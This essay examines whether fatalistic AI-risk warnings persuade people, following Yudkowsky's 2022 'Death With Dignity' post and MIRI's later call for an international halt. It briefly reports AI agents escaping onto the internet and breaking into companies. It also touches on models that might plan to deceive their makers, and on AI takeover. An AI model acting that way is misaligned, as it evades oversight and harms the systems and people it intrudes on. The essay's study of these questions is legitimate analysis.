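# Fatalistic warnings about AI: does hopelessness persuade people or make them give up?

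## The 2022 "Death With Dignity" post

A fatalistic warning about artificial intelligence is a claim that AI will almost certainly kill or permanently disempower humanity, and that nobody is likely to prevent it. Unlike most warnings about technology, it comes with no remedy, or with one that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to use. The best-known example is a post that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, published on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of his essays. He wrote that survival was unattainable and that people working on the problem should instead help humanity "die with dignity". People who share his fears have argued ever since about whether such a message persuades people or just makes them give up.

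Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which he founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. MIRI now calls for a stop to AI development, but its founders originally wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because, according to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem that researchers now call alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend even when it is far more capable than they are.

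In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The project aimed to find a new basis for AI that people could align, one that did not depend on the trial-and-adjustment training behind modern systems. Soares was unsure whether the execution, the theory or the difficulty of the subject was to blame, but he was sure that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep the project as their main effort. MIRI's research leaders remained just as pessimistic about most of other groups' proposals. Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity" fifteen months after Soares's update.

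A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. The term is loose, since people variously use it to mean extinction, an AI takeover or the loss of most of what the future could have held. It spread anyway. In 2023, according to MIRI, Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their number. In an August 2025 thread, reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025), Yudkowsky complained that the number ought to depend on what people do about the danger, that two people with the same number may have very different pictures of the problem, and that in practice it works like an astrological sign.

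### The argument

Yudkowsky began by concluding that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, so those who cared should shift their effort from survival to "slightly more dignity" than humanity would otherwise have had. Some of his reasons were technical. MIRI knew it had not solved the problem. He thought the schemes of Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, had no chance of working in time. He expected Chris Olah's research on what goes on inside neural networks to produce, at most, a highly speculative warning from someone at the AI company DeepMind that a new system might be planning to deceive its makers.

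He then imagined managers asking what they should do about the warning. Whoever found the sign would have no answer, because knowing that a system may plan to kill you does not tell you how to build one that won't. The managers would keep going, since the evidence would be uncertain and their rivals close behind. He guessed that even if DeepMind and its competitor Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. This implies that he did not see getting people to listen as the main problem, and that on his account even a perfectly persuasive warning would not have saved anyone.

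He then turned to motivation, picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped logistic curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. People near the middle can see their work move the odds, while someone at the bottom can do excellent work and double humanity's chances, but only "from 0% to 0%", which makes it hard to stay motivated. He proposed changing what people count as success, above all emotionally, so that they work for a reward they can actually get.

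Yudkowsky argued that a world that tries and fails to read an AI system's intentions is more dignified than one that never tries, and that without Olah probably nobody would try. He also thought it more dignified to die after somebody warned the managers and they found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead than to die with no warning at all. By the same principle, MIRI's failed effort added dignity, because otherwise people would have died wondering whether one serious effort might have been enough. He added, presumably not entirely seriously, that whoever helps humanity gain one extra point of dignity dies with a hundred points of their own.

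Yudkowsky then brought survival back into the argument, though with mixed feelings. He allowed that his whole picture might be wrong in a way that makes things easier. Humanity's ability to use that luck would depend on how much careful work people had already done, and so on how much dignity they were already on course for. He immediately played down this hope, arguing that when an engineer is fundamentally wrong about rockets, the rocket usually blows up earlier rather than flying further than planned. He told readers not to set their hearts on living. The passage still gives his advice a practical purpose, because the preparation helps only if his forecast turns out to be wrong.

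### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, *p*/(1 − *p*), and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, log odds are measured in bits, and each doubling of the odds adds one bit, whatever the starting odds.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Log odds in bits |
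|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −9.96 |
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | −8.96 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 66.7% | 2 to 1 | +1 |

Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% gains about one bit of log-odds, as does raising it from 50% to 66.7%. But the first step adds a tenth of a percentage point and the second adds almost seventeen. Counting in bits therefore hides the discouraging fact that the probability barely rises when it starts out low.

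Counting in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds of survival, is partly a trick, but there is a sound reason for it. Bits from separate projects add up. Ten projects that each double the odds turn 1 to 999 into 1,024 to 999, which is a 50.6% chance of survival. The first project raises the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% and the tenth raises it from 34% to 51%, though each contributes the same factor and their order is accidental. Early work that seems to change little is therefore not wasted if others follow. Yudkowsky accepted this point but did not expect it to happen. He foresaw a handful of projects that would add a few bits between them, further bad news that would take bits away, and then human extinction.

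Someone pursuing dignity might make different choices from someone who simply wants humanity to survive, depending on how they count bits. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%. A safe project is certain to raise it to 0.2%, while a long shot has a 10% chance of raising it to 5% and a 90% chance of changing nothing. The long shot gives an overall survival chance of 0.59%, nearly three times as good as the safe project. Averaging bits over the possible results still favours the safe project, which gains one bit against an average of 0.57 for the long shot. Working out the overall chance first and then converting it to bits favours the long shot, which gains about 2.6. Yudkowsky defines dignity in terms of humanity's odds of survival, so the natural reading is to work out the overall chance first, and on that reading more dignity is the same thing as a better chance of survival.

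The zeros in the post cannot be literal, because a chance of exactly 0% stays at 0% however often one doubles it, and its log odds are minus infinity. They stand for some small number that Yudkowsky never named. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* records his reply to a commenter who suggested in 2025 that the fashion for p(doom) had grown out of the post. He said that the post was about changes in log odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". He is right that it gave no such number, but he had also called survival unattainable, and few readers will have thought he meant 20%.

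### The six questions

Most of the post is a series of questions from an imagined reader, numbered Q1 to Q6, with Yudkowsky's replies. Q1 asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky called that ridiculous, since giving up would not raise the log odds, and said that fighting a little longer means dying with a little more dignity. But in the same answer he said he was trying "a little less hard" than before. He had worked hardest when he thought the chances were around 50%, on the steep part of the curve, and had partly burned himself out. Now he was taking some time off, which he felt he had earned. His reasoning is consistent, because effort improves the chances more on the steep part. Still, the first person known to have lived by this outlook eased off while telling others not to give up.

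In Q2, Yudkowsky considered whether people whose clever plan depends on a convenient assumption should act as if it were true, given that everyone dies otherwise. He said no, partly because people never stop at one assumption. Each time they meet an unwelcome fact, they reason that they're doomed if it's true, so they may as well suppose it isn't, and the probabilities multiply. Someone who makes three assumptions, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, is planning for a world that has a 0.8% chance of being the real one. He wrote that if there were a valid argument for betting everything on an unlikely premise, you would get to use it exactly once.

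He also distrusted the estimates. He expected alignment to resemble rocket prototyping or computer security, fields in which whatever can go wrong does. He thought a plan that seemed certain to work, even to him, might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. He offered this very steep discount as a judgement, without data. Readers who find it too harsh will find much of the post's gloom too harsh as well. His last reason was that desperate schemes take people and money away from work based on a realistic view of the problem, and he thought only that work could put anyone in a position to take advantage of a lucky surprise.

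In Q3 the reader asks whether to run through the streets wailing of doom. Yudkowsky advised breaking down in private or with a trusted friend instead. He argued that public panic would lead onlookers to associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves, which would hurt if a real opportunity ever came. So he was already considering in 2022 how the message affects outsiders, though he gave the subject only a few lines.

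Q4 is about the opposite temptation, to keep spirits up by pretending that things are fine. He refused, arguing mainly that if good people lie, nobody can rely on their word or coordinate with them when it matters. Q5 is about whether plain speech might drive foolish people to desperate acts. He answered that he had tried for some time not to alarm anyone, but this had not helped much, and he now thought humanity had a slightly better chance if people could talk openly, even at the risk of some panic.

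In the last question, an imagined reader points to the date and asks whether all this is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky replies, or rather a preview of what he might need to say later if matters became that desperate. When the reader expresses relief, he tells them that only they can decide which mental world to live in, and that the way to decide is to find out what is true. He adds that some people will be persuaded when very serious voices tell them AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a human across the board) is thirty years off, and he expects those people to be happier and less disruptive if they go on believing it. Just before this, he had explained that he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for anybody who might react badly. The joke was therefore meant to let some readers dismiss the post while the rest understood that he was serious.

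### Which parts were jokes

Many readers could not tell whether the post was a joke. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, soon wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed. As far as he knew, the only jokes were the title, in which MIRI "announces" death with dignity as its new strategy, and the answer to Q6. He found the title comical because neither a high estimate of doom nor a way of keeping up morale is a strategy. He said the rest was an honest account of what Yudkowsky believed and of an attitude that had helped him keep going, which he was recommending to others insofar as they shared his pessimism. Bensinger specifically denied that the post was a preview of something to be said later.

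He then went through several possible readings of the title. He said it was true that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low and would act accordingly. He said it was false that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, would require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, or had closed its mind to better news. He added that the gloom was not especially new. In 2014 the *Financial Times* had reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some important figures impressed him, and then less hopeful again. Bensinger guessed that by 2022 both men had become gloomier still, were less sure which actions would help most, and put more weight on candid conversation.

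Bensinger had numbers showing that MIRI's staff did not all agree. In May 2021 he had surveyed people who worked on long-term AI risk, and the five MIRI researchers who answered gave estimates of 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. These were not simply estimates of p(doom). According to Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), respondents had to estimate the chance that the future would turn out far less valuable than it might have been because AI systems failed to do what their deployers wanted or intended. That included extinction, but also futures in which people live on comfortably and lose most of what they might have achieved. Respondents read the question in different ways. One who gave very high figures (98% on a companion question about too little safety research, 96% on this one) expected "instant death", while another, who answered 50%, was counting worlds in which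 an AI nudges human preferences into an arbitrary shape and then satisfies them.

The sample is also small. Bensinger sent the survey to about 117 people, 17 of them at MIRI, and 44 replied. The five MIRI answers come from people who chose to state where they worked, and he warned that they might be much more pessimistic or optimistic than MIRI as a whole. The median answer to the same question across all respondents was 30%, so these five were far more worried than respondents overall.

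The spread of answers within MIRI is the more useful finding here. If each answer is read, generously, as the chance of a disaster, the respondents at 70% leave humanity a 30% chance, and one more bit, which doubles the odds, would raise that to 46%. The complaint about doubling zero does not apply to them, because they are on the steep part of the curve, where by Yudkowsky's own reasoning effort counts most. Only the two respondents at 96% and 98% are near the position the post was meant to make bearable.

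### Where the phrase came from

Yudkowsky had been using the expression for months before April 2022. In early September 2021 he held a long text chat with anonymous invited guests, and MIRI published an edited version that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). A participant asked how he would direct researchers if he were in charge. He replied that he did not know and saw no way out "through hard work alone". People could hope for a miracle and prepare for it, he said, and preparing probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the course of events he thought most likely. By a miracle he meant a surprising and helpful departure from his expectations, not necessarily something practically impossible.

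The chat has the same structure as the later post but gives fuller reasons. Asked whether the main obstacle was technical or social, he said technical. He argued that a few well-coordinated projects would not be enough, because another group would build a dangerous system three months to two years later, and nobody could align a system powerful enough to stop that group in time. Another participant asked what dying with more dignity would look like. He mentioned trying to persuade security officials that stealing and running such a system is as grave as a nuclear launch, and persuading laboratories to keep their work secret or to coordinate. He said none of this would be enough without technical progress, and that he couldn't assign research to others when he wasn't sure what to try himself. When someone proposed stirring up public fear of AI research, he doubted that it would delay the technology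 for long, and he worried that officials would treat the fear as a reason to build it first.

Before the April 2022 post, Yudkowsky had already met the objection that pessimism can bring about what it predicts. In a preface to the published chat, he credited the researcher Andrew Critch with reminding him that people who believe coordination is impossible will not try to coordinate. He then narrowed his claim, saying he thought some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather cooperate than destroy the world, and that he was pessimistic about the later period, when the technology had spread beyond them. He added that a world that ends a year later is still better than one that ends at once, and "maybe the horse will sing". The April 2022 post had no such preface, and in its summary he wrote that humanity would hardly put up a fight.

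In the discussions that MIRI published over the following months, Yudkowsky used dignity to grade failures. A document titled *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity* collects the passages, which date from November 2021 to March 2022. In one, he says that developers training an AI not to plot against them ought to train it on simple cases and test it on harder ones kept out of the training. It is less dignified to train on the test cases too, less dignified still to see bad behaviour in the test and carry on regardless, and least dignified never to have thought of having a test. He also formulated a "Law of Even Less Dignified Failure", which says that people will make a stupider mistake before they can reach the interesting one.

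Everybody dies on every rung of that ladder. Dignity here is a non-numerical measure of how competently people behaved along the way, much as one might grade a losing chess player. A reader of these exchanges pointed out that most safety researchers would reject the premise that everybody dies. They would expect the careful developers at the top to succeed, since they don't share Yudkowsky's view that such training is bound to fail once the system becomes intelligent enough. If they are right, the ladder measures safety and the talk of dying is irrelevant. The April 2022 post moved "dignity" somewhat closer to that meaning by tying it to the chance of survival.

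### The two meanings of the phrase

In ordinary English, at the bedside and in debates about assisted dying, "dying with dignity" describes a patient who accepts that treatment has failed, stops it, and spends the remaining time well. People usually wouldn't say it of someone who signs up for one more experimental drug. Under Yudkowsky's definition, however, trying the drug earns dignity if it has a real chance of helping. A person who reads the post, grieves and quietly drops their work has acted with dignity in the ordinary sense, but has earned none as Yudkowsky defines it.

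Yudkowsky must have known that his definition differs from the phrase's ordinary meaning, because he put the mismatch first among his questions. But a reader meets the ordinary meaning in the title and again in the opening summary, where he writes that survival is unattainable and the goal has to change. The definition comes only after a long stretch about death, and someone who heard the slogan second-hand would never reach it. The two senses affect even those who read everything in different ways, since the definition guides what they do and Yudkowsky meant the phrase to influence how they feel. Some of the first commenters found the phrase bracing, and others said that it amounted to giving up, whatever the mathematical definition.

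MIRI left out the phrase when it later described this period. In its 2024 account, MIRI wrote that giving up would be a mistake and that piling up optimistic assumptions would be equally mistaken, which is the main point of Q1 and Q2. It also quoted Yudkowsky's answer from the 2021 chat about the grim gameboard and the unknown miracle, but ended the quotation just before the words about dying with more dignity.

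## What MIRI told the public from 2023 to 2026

When MIRI cut the words about dignity from that quotation in January 2024, it was already asking governments to stop work on smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky had offered no such remedy in April 2022. Over the next four years, he and his colleagues addressed far larger audiences than LessWrong's on podcasts, in *Time* magazine and in a bestselling book. They still predicted that AI would kill everyone, but they presented that outcome as depending more on people's choices.

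A speaker can give a conditional warning, that disaster will come unless people do or stop doing a specific thing, or an unconditional forecast that it will come whatever they do. The 2022 post reads as an unconditional forecast, despite its arithmetic about log odds. The difference should matter to listeners, since frightened people who are given nothing to do have little reason to keep paying attention.

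The wording of a conditional warning doesn't show whether the speaker thinks people can still act on it. "If you jump, you'll break your leg" is useful to somebody standing on a wall but not to somebody who has already jumped. A warning about building AI leaves room for action only if there is some chance of stopping it from being built. Suppose that building superintelligence, meaning an AI that outdoes all of humanity at every mental task, had a 99% chance of killing everyone, and that a worldwide halt would certainly save everyone. Humanity's chance of survival would be 1% with no chance of a halt, just under 2% with a 1% chance, about 11% with a 10% chance, and just over half with a 50% chance. A speaker could say "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" in all four cases. To judge how hopeless MIRI was, we need to know how likely it thought a halt was, as well as what it thought would happen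 without one.

### The Bankless interviews

On 20 February 2023 the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, released an interview with Yudkowsky titled "We're All Gonna Die". The hosts had planned to talk about ChatGPT, among other things, and were surprised by his answers. In an introduction recorded afterwards, which opens the episode's *Full Transcript*, Hoffman said that once they reached the central claim there seemed to be no point in going on with the agenda. Adams said the answers were "bereft of hope". He was grateful for Yudkowsky's honesty, as a patient might be grateful to a doctor for telling them their illness is terminal.

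In Adams's summary, his guest believed that humanity was about to develop an AI that would destroy it and that there was "really not much we can do to stop it". Hoffman agreed that there was no way around it. These are the hosts' words, and a shaken interviewer may well make a guest sound bleaker than he was, but listeners heard them first. The introduction's only practical advice was that people who weren't ready for an existential crisis should consider skipping the episode.

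Yudkowsky's own remarks near the start were not much more encouraging. He said he hoped that the technology behind ChatGPT would soon stop improving and that a ten-year "AI winter" would follow, in which progress and investment slow sharply. But he said he didn't actually predict this, and the forecast he gave did not depend on anything Bankless listeners might do. He thought most of the money going into AI would be wasted, but that some of it would accomplish something, and that would be enough.

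Yudkowsky returned shortly afterwards to take questions from the podcast's audience. Adams read him a line, "We've given up hope, but not the fight", and asked him to reflect on it. Adams did not name the source but said he thought it was an executive director at MIRI, which would point to Nate Soares, who led the institute until Malo Bourgon took over later that year. Yudkowsky neither confirmed nor corrected the attribution, so the line is best treated as a host's recollection of something Soares may have said. It was not Yudkowsky's own slogan, though he did not object to it.

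His reply was "I mean, what else is there to do?" He added that people who have no good ideas should pursue their mediocre ones until the world ends. He was rejecting resignation, as he had in 2022, but also assuming that the world would end. When Hoffman asked how much room he left for some unforeseen solution, he said that this hope was all he had left and all he was pursuing. Like Adams, he then compared humanity's position to a terminal illness. He said his hope was like hoping that a patient with stage four cancer will suddenly fight off the disease, which can happen but usually doesn't.

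Adams also asked him what OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ought to be doing, and suggested he might say it should stop working on AI altogether. Yudkowsky instead described how he would run the company if he were its dictator. He would rename it ClosedAI, keep its research secret, break with Microsoft if possible, sell quietly to businesses and look for systems that were easier to align. He said the company would still fail and the world would be destroyed, but "they would have died with more dignity".

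The last question was how humanity might have survived if it were still alive in a hundred years. He predicted that somebody would have solved alignment. So in February 2023 his remedy was still the technical one he had given up on the year before. He asked one company to behave better, though he did not expect this to save anyone, and he asked nothing of his listeners.

### The call for a halt

On 29 March 2023, five weeks after the first Bankless episode, *Time* published an article in which Yudkowsky called for governments to shut AI development down. He was responding to an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, whose signatories wanted laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky hadn't signed because he thought they were asking for too little. He wrote that if people built a superhumanly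 intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.

In *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model, with no exceptions for governments or their armed forces. States would have to track the specialised chips used in training and be prepared to destroy a rogue data centre from the air. MIRI later described an indefinite moratorium, under an international agreement with "actual teeth", as the minimum needed. The warning was conditional, but the condition was very demanding because it required the agreement of nearly every major government. Yudkowsky was addressing those governments, and he gave ordinary readers reasons for a halt but no particular role in bringing it about.

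The next day Lex Fridman, a podcaster and AI researcher, released a long interview with Yudkowsky. At the end, Fridman asked what advice he had for high school and college students. Yudkowsky told them not to expect a long life and not to put off happiness, though he added that nobody could know the exact time. Fridman then asked whether there was still a fight worth fighting. Yudkowsky said that he meant to go down fighting but hardly knew how any more, and that it was painful to think about what to tell children. He was trying to be ready in case he was wrong in some way that left room for hope.

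He then said young people could prepare for a great public outcry aimed at shutting down the big computing clusters, and join it if it came. He didn't expect such an outcry. In the same answer, he gave students an unconditional forecast about their own lives and a task that depended on his being wrong about the public. The task was small and he sounded doubtful about it, but he had not offered the Bankless audience even that.

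In April, Yudkowsky explained to another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, why he had called for a halt he didn't expect. Patel said that governments were unlikely to adopt such a treaty, and asked what the article had been for. Yudkowsky said that he had thought so too. He had assumed the idea had no popular support, until friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry often thought that perhaps nobody should build such things. He had no cleverer plan behind the article, but concluded that he might have been wrong about public support and that it would be foolish and undignified not even to try saying what ought to be done.

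His earlier doubts about public fear and humanity's will to fight were predictions about other people, and he now admitted that he might have made them without enough evidence. But he defended the technical side of his forecast for the rest of the interview.

### The 2024 change of strategy

MIRI changed its strategy in response to this new information. In January 2024 Bourgon, its chief executive, published an update saying that the institute would now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its most important objective was to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. The second was to explain MIRI's view to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first. Research came last, including technical work on alignment, about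 which MIRI had become still more pessimistic.

Bourgon said MIRI changed because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and, after the moderate success of its communications, more hope of an international agreement. He mentioned the reception of the Bankless interview and of the *Time* article, which had been the magazine's most visited page for a week, and warnings from the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His impression was that the public and policymakers had taken the argument more seriously than MIRI expected, but he offered no measurements. MIRI's most despairing interview had therefore helped persuade it that the public was worth talking to.

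He wrote that the situation looked "a little less bleak" than it had a year earlier, but that "Policy efforts like this seem very unlikely to save us". He added that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. MIRI therefore recommended the new plan as the best available while expecting it to fail.

As a fallback, if governments weren't willing to impose a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided they had to. Officials who doubted the danger could support that without accepting MIRI's odds. The fallback also gave meaning to partial success, which the 2022 post had done only by counting bits of improvement in the odds of survival.

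In a poll in the autumn of 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that people at today's level of ability should not try to align such systems at all, and that humanity should first find a way to make some people much smarter. The halt would have to last long enough for that, and Bourgon did not suggest that anyone knew how long it would take.

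One of MIRI's own researchers objected to the remedy MIRI had chosen, not to its tone, and the institute printed the dissent alongside the announcement. The researcher did not expect substantial success with regulation in the next one to three years, and thought an institute like MIRI would do better to influence decision-makers at the AI companies and build a scientific consensus with stronger technical arguments.

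MIRI briefly repeated the change in its April 2024 newsletter, its first since 2022. It said it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, relatively speaking, about governments agreeing to stop frontier development for a very long time. "Relatively speaking" is easy to miss, and someone who read only the newsletter would have come away with a slightly more hopeful picture than someone who read the January update.

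### The conditional title

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. Its central claim, like its title, is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "If any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone everywhere will die (quoted in *AI Ethics*, a page from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped). They attach no probability or "most likely" to this claim.

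They chose the bluntness on purpose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, market-tested language and might rise up against AI if somebody made the case clearly and without ambivalence. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was less sure than the authors. In his own *Book Review* he wrote that if anyone builds it, everyone "(probably)" dies, but he still concluded that building it under present conditions would be highly unwise. His reaction shows a practical advantage of the conditional form, which is that readers can be much less confident than the authors and still support what they want.

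The last part of the book calls for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence, which the signatories would enforce by military strikes if necessary. Governments would monitor any collection of advanced chips above a very low limit, which the authors suggest setting at around eight of the best chips of 2024. The treaty would also ban research that makes AI cheaper to train, because it would let a smaller and better-hidden project succeed.

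Then they turn to what readers can do, which Yudkowsky had scarcely discussed in 2023. They ask officials and politicians to say openly that they would join such a treaty, and journalists to treat the subject as seriously as it deserves. They suggest that everyone else write to their representatives, vote, talk about the problem and protest lawfully. The book's website let people pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others also pledged, so that nobody would have to commit to a futile gesture. In the final chapter, "Where There's Life, There's Hope", they recall that many sensible people expected a nuclear war after the Second World War, and they credit its absence to people who worked to prevent one.

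That example fits a conditional warning, because mentioning people who averted a catastrophe would make little sense if one believed that nobody could avert this one. In 2023, Yudkowsky had instead used the example of terminal cancer, where the best a patient can hope for is an unexplained recovery.

The condition is hard to meet, though, because "anyone" and "anywhere on the planet" mean that no single country can meet it by holding back. MIRI had also rejected several easier alternatives. In September 2025, MIRI (2025) considered a future in which a single international project, under tight controls, did all the frontier research and every other project was banned. It concluded that by far the most likely outcome was still that everybody dies. By June 2026 it had published a sample treaty to show that a global halt was possible, and it reported in a newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*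 (2026), that a halt was the only scenario in its study of AI governance that did not carry an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

MIRI put most of its effort into pointing people to it. In a December fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that the world needed to stop the race and that this would take international coordination. It now had one team for alerting the world and another for helping policymakers respond. The book had reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Donors could see from the appeal what their money was for, which had been difficult while MIRI was still searching for a plan it believed in.

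### The anniversary

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post drew more than 150 million views. Yudkowsky replied, "Happy Coxon Day to all who will one day celebrate it." A Los Angeles Times columnist took this to mean that it was not too late to change course (*Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, 2026). That reading is fair but generous, because the greeting is only for people who survive to celebrate the day, and Yudkowsky didn't say how many he expected there to be.

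Soares made the argument at more length the same month in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, an essay for the news site Zeteo. He wrote that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything remotely like current techniques, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone on Earth will die. This is almost the same as the 2023 *Time* wording and a little softer than the book's. He also said that what he called a slightly weaker version of his view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of human extinction, had become mainstream among AI researchers.

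"Slightly" understates the difference. The odds at a 50% probability are nine times the odds at 10%, and Soares presumably puts his own figure well above 50%. But he was appealing for a halt, and somebody who believes in a 10% chance of extinction already has ample reason to want one. In 2022 the size of the number had been the point of the message, because it determined whether people should hope for survival at all, but by 2026 Soares could treat a very large disagreement about it as a detail.

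A week after Coxon's resignation, on the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting" and encouraged readers to send one to a friend or relative, because "we need all hands on deck". Most of the news they reported from the year was alarming. They wrote that Anthropic had found that one of its models could hack at the level of a nation state, and that OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet and broken into other companies. They also listed the book's admirers, from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and noted that a member of Congress, Brad Sherman, had held it up in the chamber.

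"One year closer" could refer to the disaster or to stopping it. The invitation is less ambiguous. Sending somebody a book is a modest request, but it was addressed to anyone, and a call for all hands implies that the disaster might still be prevented.

### Whether the hopelessness went away

MIRI's forecast of what happens if somebody builds superintelligence did not soften. Yudkowsky in *Time*, Soares in Zeteo and the two of them in their book all said much the same thing, with nearly the same qualification about current techniques. Days before the book appeared, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that when he first met Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky had told him there was a 99.5% chance that AI was going to kill him. As reported, that estimate was not conditional on anyone building superintelligence.

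MIRI did change its mind about the remedy. In 2021 Yudkowsky did not think that cooperation among a few projects could make up for the lack of a technical solution. By 2024 MIRI thought that coordination on a much larger scale was the most promising option left, and that technical work had little chance without it. This was a real change, and MIRI attributed it to what it had learned about the public.

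The possibility of a halt probably made little difference to the overall odds. MIRI gave no figure for its chance beyond "very unlikely". If that meant 5%, and if the other assumptions in the earlier calculation hold, humanity's chance of survival would rise from 1% to about 6%. This is a large gain by Yudkowsky's measure, more than two and a half bits, but it would hardly affect a decision such as whether to save for retirement. MIRI's message was therefore only slightly less hopeless once it included a remedy.

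MIRI's pessimism did become less visible. Bourgon told the readers of a long strategy document that the plan would very probably fail, whereas the general public got a conditional title and a request for help. These messages are consistent, since one can ask for help with a plan that will probably fail. But someone who knows only the title learns what would kill everyone and, by implication, how to prevent it, but not how likely MIRI thinks it is that people will.

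Other people also keep repeating the older message. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for the website Lawfare that December, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. He began with the announcement of "death with dignity" on 1 April 2022.

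## The case for stating the odds plainly

Defenders of the fatalistic message say that somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone should say so, and should not swap that estimate for a more useful one. They don't usually claim that the message cheers people up or recruits them. Yudkowsky made most of the case in the 2022 post, and Rob Bensinger and Nate Soares added to it later. Some of their arguments hold up well, but a couple work only if the situation is as hopeless as Yudkowsky thought it was in 2022.

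### Why not lie?

The post's imagined reader thinks lying about how much hope there is would be practical, because the liars would have plenty of money from their supporters if a real chance turned up. Yudkowsky mainly objects that people could no longer learn anything from what good people say.

Suppose a listener thinks a new AI system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and asks an expert. An honest but fallible expert calls safe systems safe nine times out of ten, and dangerous systems safe one time out of ten. On hearing "safe", the listener can be 90% confident. Now suppose the expert wants to prevent panic and calls dangerous systems safe eight times out of ten. Hearing "safe" now raises the listener's confidence from 50% to only 53%, so the expert can hardly reassure anyone, even when the system is safe.

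An expert who calls nearly everything dangerous, to make people careful, also ends up telling them almost nothing, so the argument supports giving accurate estimates rather than gloomy ones. But the argument holds only if listeners know how often the expert lies. Those who don't will believe the lie, and the expert loses credibility with them only when they find out.

Soares argued in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a page of the online supplement to the 2025 book, that people easily notice when campaigners who fear superintelligence talk about job losses or bioterrorism instead because those subjects seem more respectable. He thought the campaigners' reasoning would sound slightly wrong, and that listeners would decide they were either confused or hiding something. This is plausible, but he offered no measurements of how often listeners notice.

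Yudkowsky also distrusted anyone who concludes that lying would be for the best. He compared them to people who think that judging acts by their consequences would justify robbing a bank to give the money to the poor. They count only the money the poor receive, while other people immediately think of the insurance costs, the chance of getting caught and what happens if everyone does it. He thought people who miss these consequences should stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. This is a sensible warning about a common mistake, but it does not show that every well-meant lie must fail.

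He also gave a weaker reason. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", he wrote, meaning that he wouldn't do anything extreme and unethical unless it would really save the world, and he said that no such action existed. That reassures people only while things look hopeless. MIRI now has a remedy that it thinks could work, however unlikely that is, so it has to justify its honesty with the other reasons.

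### Hope and panic

Yudkowsky thought that lying would do the most damage just when it was supposed to help. If an unexpected chance of survival appeared, people who had been deceiving the public would suddenly have to correct the lies and ask the public to act with them, and he saw no reason why anyone would believe them.

This is a strong argument against false hope, but sincere despair causes a similar problem. A speaker who has convinced people that survival is unattainable also has to get them involved again when a chance appears. MIRI was in this position by January 2024, when it wanted support for a treaty from people who might have read that humanity would hardly put up a fight. It had not deceived them, so it could explain why it had changed its mind without first admitting to a lie. But anyone who had stopped following the subject because of the earlier forecast was unlikely to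 hear the explanation.

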